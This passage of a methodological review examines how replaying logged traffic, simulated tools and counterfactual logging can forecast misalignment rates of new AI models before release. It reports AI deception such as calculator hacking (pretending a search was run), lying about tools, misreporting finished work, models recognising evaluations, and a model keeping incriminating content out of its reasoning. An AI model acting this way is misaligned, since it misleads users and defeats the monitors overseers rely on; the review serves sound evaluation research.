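The method's best result is in the first row, lying about tools. The rate more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly, which no forecast based on the old model's rate could have done. But the simulation also predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would fall by half, when in fact it rose.

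To score a forecast $p_c$ against the observed share $\hat\theta_c$, the registered test used the binomial negative log-likelihood per response, which is lower when the forecast makes the observed count more probable:

$$
L_c=-\big[\hat\theta_c\log p_c+(1-\hat\theta_c)\log(1-p_c)\big]
$$

Simulation scored better than the old rates in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average. Common failures dominate this average. The simulation's bad forecast for fabricated facts hurt its average about 70 times as much as its better forecast for extremism helped. Extremism occurred only 4.6 times per 100,000 responses. A method's average score can therefore depend very little on how well it predicts the rarest failures, which may be the most serious.

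The second registered hypothesis was that simulation would beat rates derived from the challenging prompts. To get those rates, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category to the results of three earlier models. This is a weak baseline, because three points give little evidence of whether a line fits. Simulation did better in six of nine categories.

After seeing the outcomes, the team found two errors in its inputs, both of which had favoured simulation. A coding error had made the challenging-prompt estimates worse than they should have been, and a transcription error had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7. Each p-value in the table is the probability of a result at least this favourable to simulation if simulation had no real advantage.

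| Version of the analysis | Against GPT-5.2's rates | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, April, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after the outcomes were known | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The last figure is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmatory, because they settled the final analysis after seeing the outcomes. They deserve credit for publishing all three versions. They were clearly right to correct the mistakes, and the corrections made their method look worse.

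They say the simulation failed to predict GPT-5.4's rates better than GPT-5.2's rates did because many rates barely changed between the two models, while the simulation has a fairly constant bias of its own. The simulation had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. However, this comparison favors the simulation, because the first group includes only categories where the old rate is wrong by at least that factor. Nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

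### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is a small deception that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic but acts as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues later simulated GPT-5.1's deployment using recorded conversations with GPT-5. Their automated audit would have found this behavior before release, even though GPT-5 had never shown it.

This is the best evidence that replay can reveal new behaviour, but it is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common. Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, so the audit has had only one chance to succeed. An audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found no new kind of failure.

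Calculator hacking also produced the study's worst forecast. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, down from 11.0 for GPT-5.2. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The system card had described the pilot results as a sign that very significant increases were unlikely, especially in the most concerning categories. In production, calculator hacking and lying about tools both roughly tripled, though neither is catastrophic.

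### Old prefixes and an unfaithful environment

A forecast can miss for two reasons. The prefixes may differ from those the new model will meet, or the simulation may run the model differently from the real product. Once GPT-5.4 had its own traffic, Williams and colleagues could separate the two by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own prefixes. On a logarithmic scale, the parts add up:

$$
\log\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\underbrace{\log\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}}_{\text{old prefixes}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{environment}}
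$$

Here $r(5.4)$ is the rate in production. In the first term on the right, only the prefixes differ. In the second, the model and the source of the prefixes are the same, so apart from chance, any difference comes from the simulation. The terms can have opposite signs, so a forecast may look accurate because the two errors cancel.

The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment alone must have lowered the estimate for calculator hacking at least eightfold. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was that they sampled responses with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT, a mismatch they have since fixed. This explanation is plausible for calculator hacking in particular, because that behavior depends on how the model reaches its browser tool.

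That is encouraging, since engineers can fix software but can't obtain next month's conversations. But the small prefix error was measured on only one upgrade, between similar models in the same product. Williams and colleagues warn against taking it as evidence that the method would still work after a large jump in a model's capabilities, which could bring requests that no old log contains. For ordinary drift, they suggest taking prefixes from the most recent weeks instead of the longer period they used.

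Neither term covers mistakes by the grader, because the same grader produces both the forecast and the measured rate used to check it. If the grader wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless responses and the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, the forecast and the measured rate will both be about 11 in 100,000, which is 11 times too high. If the grader always overlooks a failure, both will be zero.

No later release has yet provided a second clean test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of GPT-5.5 on its own prefixes, which had a median error factor of 1.2 for disallowed content. This suggests that the environment has improved, but the simulation doesn't test old prefixes or behaviors such as calculator hacking. OpenAI also published forecasts for GPT-5.5 before its release, but then changed the simulation too much to compare them fairly with the outcomes.

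OpenAI now forecasts changes between models by comparing a simulation of the new model with one of the old, so that errors common to both simulations cancel out. This method predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its series, would produce 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5, a rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses. OpenAI judged that the increase did not materially change the model's risk and released the model.

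### Whether the model can tell

A model may behave differently in a test, so Williams and colleagues used three methods to measure GPT-5.2's awareness of being evaluated. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify each conversation as real traffic or a test. They also had one monitor search the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test. A second monitor searched for metagaming, OpenAI's term for reasoning about how a task is graded, rewarded or overseen when those details are not part of the scenario, for example about whether hidden tests will run on the answer.

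| GPT-5.2 | Real traffic | Simulated deployment | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| States that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic | 1.2% to 26.8%, alignment tests only |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The traditional evaluations included coding tasks, mathematics problems and scenarios meant to elicit deception. The classifier seems to have recognised them mainly by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

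The gap in the first row is large enough to show that real prefixes look more like real use than invented ones do. The resulting failure rates may still be untrustworthy, because a low average rate of awareness can hide awareness in the conversations that matter most. Metagaming in 0.12% of responses is 120 in 100,000, and 17 of the 20 tracked failures were rarer than that in GPT-5.2's traffic. In principle, awareness could affect every situation in which one of those 17 failures would otherwise occur.

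Tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last read it, seem to be one trigger for awareness. They also occur in real sessions. The simulation had fewer of them, which may explain why the model showed slightly less awareness there than in real traffic. But Williams and colleagues also note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour, so in this case the conditions for awareness and misaligned behaviour overlap.

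This experiment also replayed GPT-5.2 on its own conversations. A new candidate's prefix would contain replies it didn't write, and their style could reveal the replay. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides some later evidence from 54,218 coding tasks by OpenAI employees, replayed with simulated tools. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replays and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. Old prefixes, imperfect tools and models that are better at recognizing evaluations could each have contributed to the difference.

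Astra had 53% fewer serious misalignment flags than Sol in that simulation. When OpenAI dropped the tasks in which either model had voiced awareness, the reduction was 57%, so voiced awareness doesn't explain Astra's better result, though unvoiced awareness might. According to the same card, Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, which weakens both this check and the graders that look for deception.

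### Public conversations instead of private ones

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat as a public substitute. WildChat holds about a million conversations, recorded from April 2023 to May 2024, from people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for letting the collectors publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll regenerated the last response in about 100,000 of these conversations with each of five newer OpenAI models and compared the failure rates with those in production.

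The old WildChat conversations were surprisingly useful. Rates from replaying them had a correlation of 0.65 with production rates, and 95% were within a factor of 11. The replays also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a similar rate to production, even though people wrote the prompts before that behavior existed. For the three models that Williams and colleagues tested with both sources, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT traffic. WildChat identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This gives an outside auditor some help, but not enough to settle a close comparison.

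Auditors usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error in the misalignment categories from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. Most categories were little affected, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, which makes sense because a grader can hardly tell that a model is hiding its doubts without seeing its reasoning.

Sheahan and Carroll also ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to flag responses as misaligned. They could compare the resulting ranking for 11 of the models with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. This is surprising, since WildChat is mostly short, ordinary chat, and 3% of the sampled conversations consist of a single greeting.

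Sheahan and Carroll suggest two explanations for the agreement. Everyday failures may predict dangerous ones, or Petri's overall score may largely reflect common faults, such as made-up facts and excessive compliance. They don't know which is right. If it is the second, the agreement gives no reason to trust chat logs as a guide to rare, serious harm.

WildChat's raw errors were about 37 times as large for the failures most closely tied to agents as for the other categories. Sheahan and Carroll put six categories in this group: misreporting finished work, promising to work in the background, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty.

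The factor of 37 is hard to interpret. These six make up most of the eight misalignment categories, whose average error was a factor of only 3.6, so the 37 must come from a different calculation. It may be so large because raw ratios become enormous when WildChat yields almost no cases of a failure. Errors in the six were also significantly larger on a measure that allows for chance in small counts, so the weakness seems real. It could be worse for agents, because Sheahan and Carroll checked their estimates against ChatGPT traffic, which contains far fewer agentic sessions than Codex traffic.

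## Replay when the agent's actions change its environment

Single-response replay suits chat, where the evaluator needs little more than the conversation so far. Williams and colleagues point out that an agent's run can include hundreds of tool calls. Each result can depend on what the agent has already done. A candidate will make calls that the deployed agent never made, and the log won't contain their results, so the evaluator has to get them another way.

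### The open-loop assumption

The easiest place to get tool results for a replay is the log. Whenever the candidate calls a tool, the evaluator returns the result that the deployed agent received at the same step. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) describes this as assuming an open loop, in which the rest of the recorded run would have happened even if another model had chosen one of the steps. Real agents work in a closed loop, where each action affects the next observation.

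In the earlier notation, a real tool result $o_{t+1}$ comes from $P(\cdot\mid h_t,a_t)$, where $h_t$ and $a_t$ are the candidate's own history and action. Replay instead draws it from $P(\cdot\mid h_t^{\text{log}},a_t^{\text{log}})$. The two distributions are guaranteed to match only while the candidate does exactly what the deployed agent did.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to raise a timeout from 30 to 60 seconds. The settings file also has a line that makes the program retry three times.

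| Step | Deployed agent | Recorded result | Candidate agent | True result for the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the file | timeout=30, retries=3 | Reads the file | timeout=30, retries=3 |
| 2 | Changes 30 to 60 | File saved | Replaces the whole file with "timeout=60" | File saved |
| 3 | Reads the file again | timeout=60, retries=3 | Reads the file again | timeout=60 |

At step 3, the candidate makes the same call as the deployed agent, but the recorded result is now wrong. The candidate sees an intact file and tells the user that the job is done. The replay misses both the lost line and how the candidate would have reacted to the loss. The candidate might have restored the line or said nothing.

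Some departures from the recorded actions are harmless. For example, listing the folder's contents before editing would not have changed the file. But if every departure affected later results, and the candidate chose the recorded action with probability 0.9 at each of 50 steps, only about nine of the 50 recorded results would be valid on average.

### Answering calls from recordings

In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam of Oracle (2026) call this kind of test mock replay. Their example is an agent that investigates outages. A new model or prompt version receives the old tool outputs, and the evaluator compares its observations, inferences and final diagnosis with the original ones. Mock replay makes no live calls, so it can't damage anything. They plan to try it on 50 past incidents but have not yet reported results.

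Mock replay works well for diagnosis because most of the agent's calls only read information. In the Oracle example, the agent finds that a database's network listener is down on one machine and traces the fault to a lack of memory. Mock replay can test whether a new model draws the same conclusion from that evidence, but not whether it would have looked for the evidence, since the model receives it regardless.

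A stricter system returns a recorded result only if the log has a matching call, so it needs a rule for calls without a match. *Firefly* (2026) returns an error, while *GroupTravelBench* (2026) has a language model write a plausible response based on the eight most similar recorded calls. Neither rule helps at step 3 of the settings example, because that call has a match.

*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) also returns an error, and acknowledges that an agent taking an entirely new route therefore fails the task even if the route would have worked. In a safety test, an agent that tries to delete a database gets an error, so the evaluator can count the attempt but can't see what the agent would have done after succeeding. The errors could also raise the candidate's failure rate, since unexpected tool failures often provoke misbehaviour.

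Recordings also go out of date. Kamiński and colleagues repeated 246 recorded runs on live services, and only 33% of the calls that completed gave the same result as before. Nearly all the others still worked but returned something different. Results from developer tools matched 90% of the time, while those from scholarly and government search services matched only 19% to 25%. The benchmark uses recordings because models tested on different days would otherwise face different tasks. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but it doesn't improve the recordings as a forecast of what an agent will encounter next month.

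### Forking live coding runs

Gonuguntla measured how soon recorded results become invalid when a different model takes over. The study is about routers, which save money by choosing a model for each request or step, and which developers often evaluate from logged outputs. It used two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, on GitHub issues from SWE-bench Verified. The procedure was:

1. Let one model work on a task until it finishes or reaches the limit of 50 steps.
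2. Choose fork points at 30% and 70% of the run's length. For each, start a fresh container and repeat the recorded commands up to that point.
3. Give the transcript so far to the other model and let it continue. As a control, do the same with the original model.

Six sweeps, each of 30 tasks, produced about 900 runs, including 717 forks that could be scored. Rebuilding the environment seems to have worked, since only one of 11,702 repeated commands returned a different exit code. An exit code records only whether a command succeeded, so this check wouldn't catch every difference in output.

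The table shows how much of the original run changed after the fork. The third column is the edit distance between the two lists of commands (the fewest commands to insert, delete or replace to turn one list into the other) divided by the length of the longer list. The fourth is the share of the original run's remaining steps that came before the first different command.

| Switch | Fork | Later commands changed (control) | Recorded states still valid (control) |
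|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large | 30% | 94% (67%) | 3% (27%) |
| Small to large | 70% | 75% (49%) | 34% (63%) |
| Large to small | 30% | 90% (23%) | 8% (74%) |
| Large to small | 70% | 61% (16%) | 39% (86%) |

About three quarters of early swaps departed from the record at the first command. Later swaps departed less, perhaps because the new model inherited more finished work. In all four rows, the swaps changed significantly more than the controls.

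Under this measure, any difference in a command's text counts as a departure. A model that lists a folder with one extra option gets a validity of zero from that step on, even though the files are the same. The true share of usable results is therefore probably higher than the share in the table.

The small model's controls were also noisy, departing from its own earlier run in 90% to 96% of cases even though both models ran at temperature zero. Gonuguntla attributes this to how the server batches requests for that model's compressed weights. The large model's controls were much steadier, so Gonuguntla treats the switches from large to small as the cleanest evidence.

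However, the noisy small model produced the swapped runs in that direction, so its randomness may explain some of the 66-point gap between swap and control after an early fork. The gap is only about 22 points when measured against the small model's controls. Changing the model clearly matters, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

A recorded result is just as invalid when the server's randomness changed the action as when anything else did. Replaying the small model on its own log would have left only 27% of the recorded states valid after an early fork.

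### Predicting success from the log

In five forks, swapping models changed whether the agent solved the task, while none of the 359 controls changed the outcome. Switching to the large model turned failure into success on one task at the early fork and on another at both forks. Switching to the small model turned success into failure on a third task at both forks. These five changes are limited evidence because they involve only three tasks. If swaps and controls were equally likely to change an outcome, the changes in all three tasks would come from swaps one time in eight.

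Gonuguntla also tested a log-stitching evaluator. To predict what happens when the large model takes over partway, it looks up whether the large model solved the same task in a logged run of its own. It was right on 351 of 356 forks, but nearly every run failed. It missed all three real successes and predicted two that never happened. Always predicting failure would have been wrong only three times.

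The evaluator's predicted code changes were also wrong. Their average similarity to what the switch actually produced was at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even when the evaluator used a model's log to predict that same model's control run, the similarity was only 0.31 for the small model and 0.53 for the large one.

The study's main weakness is that the agents were bad at the tasks. In each sweep, the original runs solved at most one task in 30. In the sweeps at full difficulty, the large model used up its 50 steps without submitting anything in 24 of 30 runs, and the small one did so in 17. Stronger models might diverge less from each other's paths, since struggling agents may vary more in what they try. But they might also diverge more, if they have more good routes to choose from. Recorded states quickly became invalid for these two models, but the study doesn't show how often replay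 would rank two good agents in the wrong order, and Gonuguntla doesn't claim that it does.

### Simulated tools at OpenAI

Another option is to have a language model simulate the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this with roughly 120,000 of OpenAI employees' Codex sessions. Giving an unreleased model the real tools would have been unsafe because it could have leaked information or damaged live systems during the test meant to forecast such harm. The sessions came from GPT-5.4, the model being tested was GPT-5.5, and another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools.

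The researchers gave the simulator four aids:

- **The original session.** If the candidate repeats a recorded call, the simulator can return the same result. It can adapt the result for a similar call, and can reproduce failures such as a lost connection.
- **The codebase as it was at the time**, in a container and including files the employee had not committed. The simulator can run commands there if they don't need a network or other outside systems.
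- **A searchable database** of calls and responses from other sessions, which shows what a tool's output normally looks like.
- **Read-only access** to network services, so that the simulator can check what a request would probably have returned.

To test realism, the researchers showed a discriminator based on GPT-5.4 the start of a session and two versions of its last turn, one real and one simulated. The discriminator mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time with a basic simulator and 49.5% of the time with all four aids, about the rate expected from guessing. The researchers had refined the prompts for both the simulator and the discriminator over eight rounds, so the test did not rely on an untuned discriminator.

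OpenAI also found that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions with simulated tools, its misbehaviour rates were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. GPT-5.5 looked more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

The same-model comparison is an easy test because GPT-5.4 is likely to repeat many of its own calls, and the simulator can then copy the recorded results. Williams and colleagues note that the original session helps less when a candidate takes a very different path. Some of GPT-5.5's extra misbehaviour could therefore come from less accurate simulated tool results. The sample included only sessions for which OpenAI had the full state of the code, so it may underrepresent work on remote systems.

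### Realistic results with the wrong consequences

A win rate near 50% means that the discriminator can seldom tell which version is real, but the simulator may still get the effects of an action wrong. In the settings example, a simulator that returned "timeout=60, retries=3" at step 3 would look realistic while hiding the damage.

Averages can also hide rare mistakes. Suppose a simulator is flawless in 99% of sessions and makes an obvious mistake in the other 1%. The discriminator would be right half the time in the first group and every time in the second, so the simulator's win rate would be $0.99\times0.5=49.5\%$, the same as OpenAI's result. But a 1% error rate (1,000 sessions in 100,000) is far higher than the rates of most failures that a safety evaluator wants to measure.

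*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether language models can predict the consequences of a tool call. Seven models were given the current state of a small software environment, a tool call and the tool's code, and had to predict both the tool's message and the new state. For calls that changed nothing, every model got the state right at least 99% of the time. For the 300 calls that changed something, GPT-5.4 predicted the message exactly 75.7% of the time but the new state only 22.7% of the time. No other model did much better at predicting the new state.

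The scoring is harsh, since one wrong field makes the whole state wrong. Some fields record when the tool ran, which a model can't predict. But only 28% of GPT-5.4's failures on calls with at least three changes involved a value of this kind, so the rest need another explanation.

Some errors came from rules that the models made up. In one case, a tool accepted three wildlife sightings with valid latitudes, but GPT-5.4 predicted that it would reject them because the latitudes were invalid. In a safety test, the same mistake could turn a harmful action into a failed attempt and make the candidate look safer than it is.

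OpenAI's simulator has an advantage over the models in this benchmark because it can actually run many commands. The benchmark's results are more relevant to the effects the simulator still has to predict, such as changes to a remote database. Read-only access can show what the database contains, but not how a deletion would affect everything that depends on it.

Simulated tools can still be useful for judging whether an agent completes its task. In *Gecko* (2026), a language-model judge recognised 96.7% of successful runs with real tools and 91.3% with simulated ones. It recognised 87.5% of failures in both cases. But an error of about five percentage points would be too large for measuring a harm rate of 1 in 20,000.

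### Costs, risks and blind spots

The evaluator can also rebuild the original environment, as Shi and colleagues did from coding traces, or fork a run from a saved copy of everything the agent was using. The table compares these options with the two that need fewer resources.

| Source of tool results | Cost | Risk during the test | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded outputs | Low: only the candidate has to run | None from tool calls | Effects of new actions, and how the agent reacts to them |
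| Simulated tools | Moderate: a second model answers the calls, and the aids take work to build | Low, though a read-only query can send private text to an outside service | Consequences that the simulator gets wrong |
| Rebuilt environment | High to set up, then cheap to reuse | Low if the container has no network access | Files that the trace didn't capture, remote systems and other people |
| Live fork | High: needs saved states or repeated commands, a full run and controls | Serious if the fork can reach real accounts | Effects that would appear only after the run, and differences in timing |

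*SWE-World* (2026) uses a mixed design that carries out file edits for real but has a trained model predict what happens when the agent runs code, so it doesn't need a container for each project. This design would catch the lost line in the settings file because the file is real, but the model could wrongly predict that the program still works without that line.

Live forks are the most faithful option, but they aren't exact copies either. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) describes an agent that tries several possible actions in parallel, each in a virtual machine restored to the current state. Installing Spotify took four seconds on the main machine and more than five on a copy, so an agent that checked after four seconds could find it installed on the main machine but not on the copy.

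Forking also requires a saved state. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) saves the conversation, the agent's state, the tools' state and the random seed before each user turn, then restarts from there without regenerating the earlier turns. Ordinary field logs rarely contain all of this. A snapshot also can't include outside systems such as a customer's inbox or a bank, so if a forked agent sends a real email, deleting the virtual machine won't undo it.

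An evaluator can keep costs down by using recordings while they remain valid. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a debugging tool that answers calls from the record up to a chosen step, checking that each call matches, and then runs everything live. An evaluation could instead switch when the candidate first departs from the record, and use a container or simulator in place of live systems.

Suppose that in 300 of 10,000 replayed sessions, the candidate overwrites a file that the deployed agent only edited. The evaluator could rebuild those 300 sessions first, to see how much damage the candidate does and whether it notices. The evaluator would also need to rebuild a random sample of the other sessions where the candidate departs from the log, since a departure that looks harmless can lead to damage many steps later.

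## Hidden reasons behind logged choices, and counterfactual logging

Rerunning old sessions with a candidate agent shows what it would do, but usually not whether the customer it paid was an impostor. Outcomes like that come from real use, and they can mislead an evaluator when an unrecorded factor influenced both the logged choice and its result, which statisticians call confounding. The most dependable remedy is to make some choices at random during deployment, but some customers then bear the consequences of choices the system would normally avoid.

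### When the better agent looks worse

Suppose a company's developers can each choose between a fast coding agent and a stronger one, and they send most of their hard tasks to the stronger agent.

| Solve rate | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All logged tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger agent | 95% of 200 | 60% of 800 | 67% of 1,000 |
| Fast agent | 90% of 900 | 40% of 100 | 85% of 1,000 |

The stronger agent does better on both kinds of task, but its overall solve rate is 18 percentage points lower than the fast agent's. If each agent had tried all 2,000 tasks, the stronger one would have solved about 79% and the fast one about 68%.

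Here $A$ is the agent, $Y$ is the outcome and $U$ is the unrecorded difficulty. The log gives $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid A=a]$, the average outcome among tasks that developers chose to send to agent $a$. The company wants to know $\mathbb{E}[Y(\mathrm{do}(A=a))]$, the average outcome if every task went to agent $a$. For the stronger agent, the first average is 67% and the second is 79%.

If the log recorded difficulty, an analyst could compare the agents on easy and hard tasks separately. Bottou and colleagues give the example of kidney stone treatments, where open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive treatment in 83%. Surgery had the higher success rate for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Its overall rate was lower because doctors had used it more often on large stones, which were harder to treat. Splitting the data helps only with recorded factors,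 and Bottou and colleagues say the real problem is the factors nobody knows about.

An agent's own actions are less prone to confounding than a user's choice of agent. A model acts on its input and on random numbers, so if the trace holds the complete input, the action has no hidden reason. Confounding returns when the trace is missing part of the input, for example if the refund agent skips the identity check mainly on small refunds and the trace leaves out the amounts. It also returns when the agent doesn't make the whole decision, for example because a router picks the model or a supervisor approves the payment.

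Estimators can agree with one another even when hidden factors behind the logged choices bias them all. *JUBILEE* (Prado, de Jesus and colleagues, 2026) simulated a debt collector with a million loans per run, where borrowers with hidden payment difficulties received more contact. Several standard estimators gave similar values for a policy of visiting borrowers in person, but all were about a fifth too low. The confidence intervals of a doubly robust estimator usually contained the true value when the hidden factors didn't affect the collector's choices, and mostly missed it when they did.

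The simulated collector also made 8% of its eligible decisions at random and flagged them in the log. Estimates from those decisions alone avoided the large error, but their intervals were about three times as wide. The simulation isn't calibrated to real loans, so the size of the error may not carry over to other systems.

### A small experiment plus replay

A company whose users choose their own models has the same problem, but it can also rerun those models on old requests. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows what these reruns add. It combines three sources of data: a large log of ordinary use, a small experiment that assigns models at random and records the outcomes, and a simulator that reruns each model on stored requests.

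Let $x$ be a request, $a$ a model, $m$ the model's output and $y$ the outcome, such as whether the user was satisfied. The experiment gives $r^\star(x,m)$, the average outcome when a model answers request $x$ with output $m$. The simulator gives $p_{\text{sim}}(m\mid x,a)$, the probability that model $a$ produces that output. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that under five assumptions, the value of model $a$ on request $x$ is

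$$
q(x,a)=\mathbb{E}_{m\sim p_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid x,a)}\big[r^\star(x,m)\big]
$$

Suppose half the users of a help assistant like short answers and half like detailed ones, and the log doesn't record who likes what.

| Share satisfied | Short answer | Detailed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Users who like short answers | 90% | 70% |
| Users who like detailed answers | 10% | 90% |
| Average in the experiment | 50% | 80% |

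In replay, model A writes a detailed answer 70% of the time and model B 30% of the time, so model A's value is $0.7\times80\%+0.3\times50\%=71\%$ and model B's is 59%. But if the users who like short answers all choose B and the others all choose A, the log will show 84% satisfaction for B and 66% for A, which reverses the ranking.

The five assumptions are:

1. The experiment assigns models at random, whoever the user is.
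2. A rerun produces outputs with the same probabilities as live use would, and any output it produces could also have occurred in the experiment.
3. The same user, request and output lead to the same distribution of outcomes in the log, in the experiment and after release.
4. Once the request and the model are fixed, the user's hidden traits have no effect on the output.
5. The requests in the experiment come from the population that the company cares about.

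Under assumptions 1 and 4, each output in the experiment reaches a fair mix of users, so its average score is fair too. Under assumption 3, that score also applies to ordinary use. Assumption 2 gives the frequency of each output, and assumption 5 lets the company average over requests.

This argument does not use the large log, however many records it holds. The log can only help reduce the error afterwards, for example as training data for a rough predictor of outcomes that the experiment then corrects.

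For a model that took part in the experiment, randomisation alone gives an unbiased estimate of its average outcome, although Jin and Syrgkanis say that identification needs both the experiment and the simulator. With replay, each rated output also counts as evidence about every other model that writes similar outputs. The theorem covers only models that took part, but the same reasoning should extend to a new candidate whose outputs resemble those in the experiment, which would be the most useful case for a developer deciding on a release.

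Jin and Syrgkanis also compared six ways of combining the data. In one test, they used real news articles and summaries by 20 systems, but built the log and the experiment by resampling those summaries. They measured regret, which is the reward lost by failing to recommend the best system for each article. With 2,000 log records and 20 randomised ratings, the best method that used the log had a regret of 0.0128, compared with 0.0170 for the experiment alone. With 200 ratings, the experiment alone had a regret of 0.0121, lower than every method that used the log. The log alone also had a regret of 0.0128, so the confounding built into this test seems to have increased regret only slightly.

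In a second test, on code patches, one method used the log only to learn a compact description of each patch from features such as its size, then fitted that description to the experiment's outcomes. It did well when the reward depended mostly on such features, but fell behind when the reward depended more on whether the patch fixed the bug. Measuring harm this way could run into the same problem, because a description learned from everyday quality could omit whatever predicts a rare, serious failure.

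### Why agents break the single-round assumption

Assumption 4 is reasonable when a model answers one self-contained request, but less so when an agent asks questions and reacts to the answers. Suppose the refund agent asks for the postcode on the order before deciding whether to pay. The account holder knows it, but an impostor has to guess. The customer's identity can then lead the same agent to act differently in two sessions with the same opening request, and it also determines whether a payment is harmful.

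Adding the reply to $x$ doesn't solve the problem. A candidate might have asked for the last four digits of a card instead, so the reply depends partly on which agent was running. Jin and Syrgkanis acknowledge that the assumption fails in multi-round interactions and leave them to future work.

A live A/B test that randomly assigns an agent to each whole session doesn't require replay or assumption 4, but it needs many sessions to detect rare harms. Commercial tools for such tests are starting to appear. For example, InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) describes a feature for comparing versions of an agent on real production traffic.

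### Three practices called counterfactual logging

Developers use "counterfactual logging" for at least three practices, which support very different claims. A book chapter from the publisher Manning recommends logging all possible actions and their probabilities, which an evaluator needs when a system randomises its choices. Spotify uses the term for recording what another system would have shown a user. tianpan.co's *Counterfactual Logging* (2026) uses it for storing everything a model saw, so that a later model can process the same request.

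| Practice | What it can identify | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise some choices and store their propensities | The average outcome under any candidate whose actions the randomisation covered | Outcomes of actions that the system never tried |
| Store another version's shadow decision, which nobody carries out | How often, and in which situations, the two versions differ | The outcome of the shadow decision wherever they differ |
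| Store enough state to rerun the decision | What any later model would do next from the recorded point | The outcome, and everything that follows a new action |

Suppose the shop runs its refund candidate in shadow mode for 100,000 sessions. The candidate proposes to pay without an identity check in about 10,000 of them. By chance, the deployed agent also skips the check in about 10 of those, so the log holds outcomes for only about 10 of the 10,000 proposals. The shop learns the skip rate accurately, but the candidate's harm rate could be anywhere from almost 0% to about 10%.

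In a shadow decision, unlike in a later rerun, the candidate sees the live order database and can run on the real serving software. Using that software would avoid the mismatch that OpenAI suspected had caused its worst replay errors. But the deployed agent's action determines what happens next, so each shadow decision tests the candidate on only one step.

Some companies run triggered A/B tests, which combine shadow decisions with a live experiment. Each session runs one version live and computes the other's choice in the background, and the analyst compares only the sessions where the two choices differ. If the choices differ in 5% of sessions, this can reduce the variance of the estimated effect about twentyfold, because it removes the noise from sessions that the change couldn't affect. The gain would be small for the refund shop's harm rate, since nearly all the harm happens in sessions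 where the two agents differ.

Bottou and colleagues explain why stored state can't replace randomisation. To find an outcome by rerunning a system, an evaluator must know every link from the changed part to the outcome. This is possible for an image classifier, where the correct label is already known, but not for the refund shop, because no program can compute whether a stranger is an impostor. Reweighting doesn't need this knowledge because the log already contains real people's reactions.

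### From news articles to blocked payments

Websites were the first to randomise on a large scale for this purpose. For a share of its front-page traffic, Yahoo picked the main article at random from about 20. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) used the log of these visits in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*. To evaluate a new algorithm, they kept only the visits where it would have chosen the article the visitor saw.

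When each logged article is chosen uniformly at random from $K$ articles, each visit has a $1/K$ chance of being kept, whatever the algorithm prefers. Li and colleagues prove that the kept visits therefore have the same distribution as visits on which the algorithm was actually running. However, the method discards 19 of every 20 visits, so it would have used about two million of their roughly 40 million. The estimated click rates came very close to those from live traffic.

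Even here, some choices had hidden reasons, because unlogged business rules sometimes forced an article onto the page. When Li and colleagues later compared live algorithms, they found that the rules changed every algorithm's click rate by roughly the same factor on a given day, so the comparisons still held. They also warn that choosing uniformly at random may not be feasible where mistakes have serious consequences.

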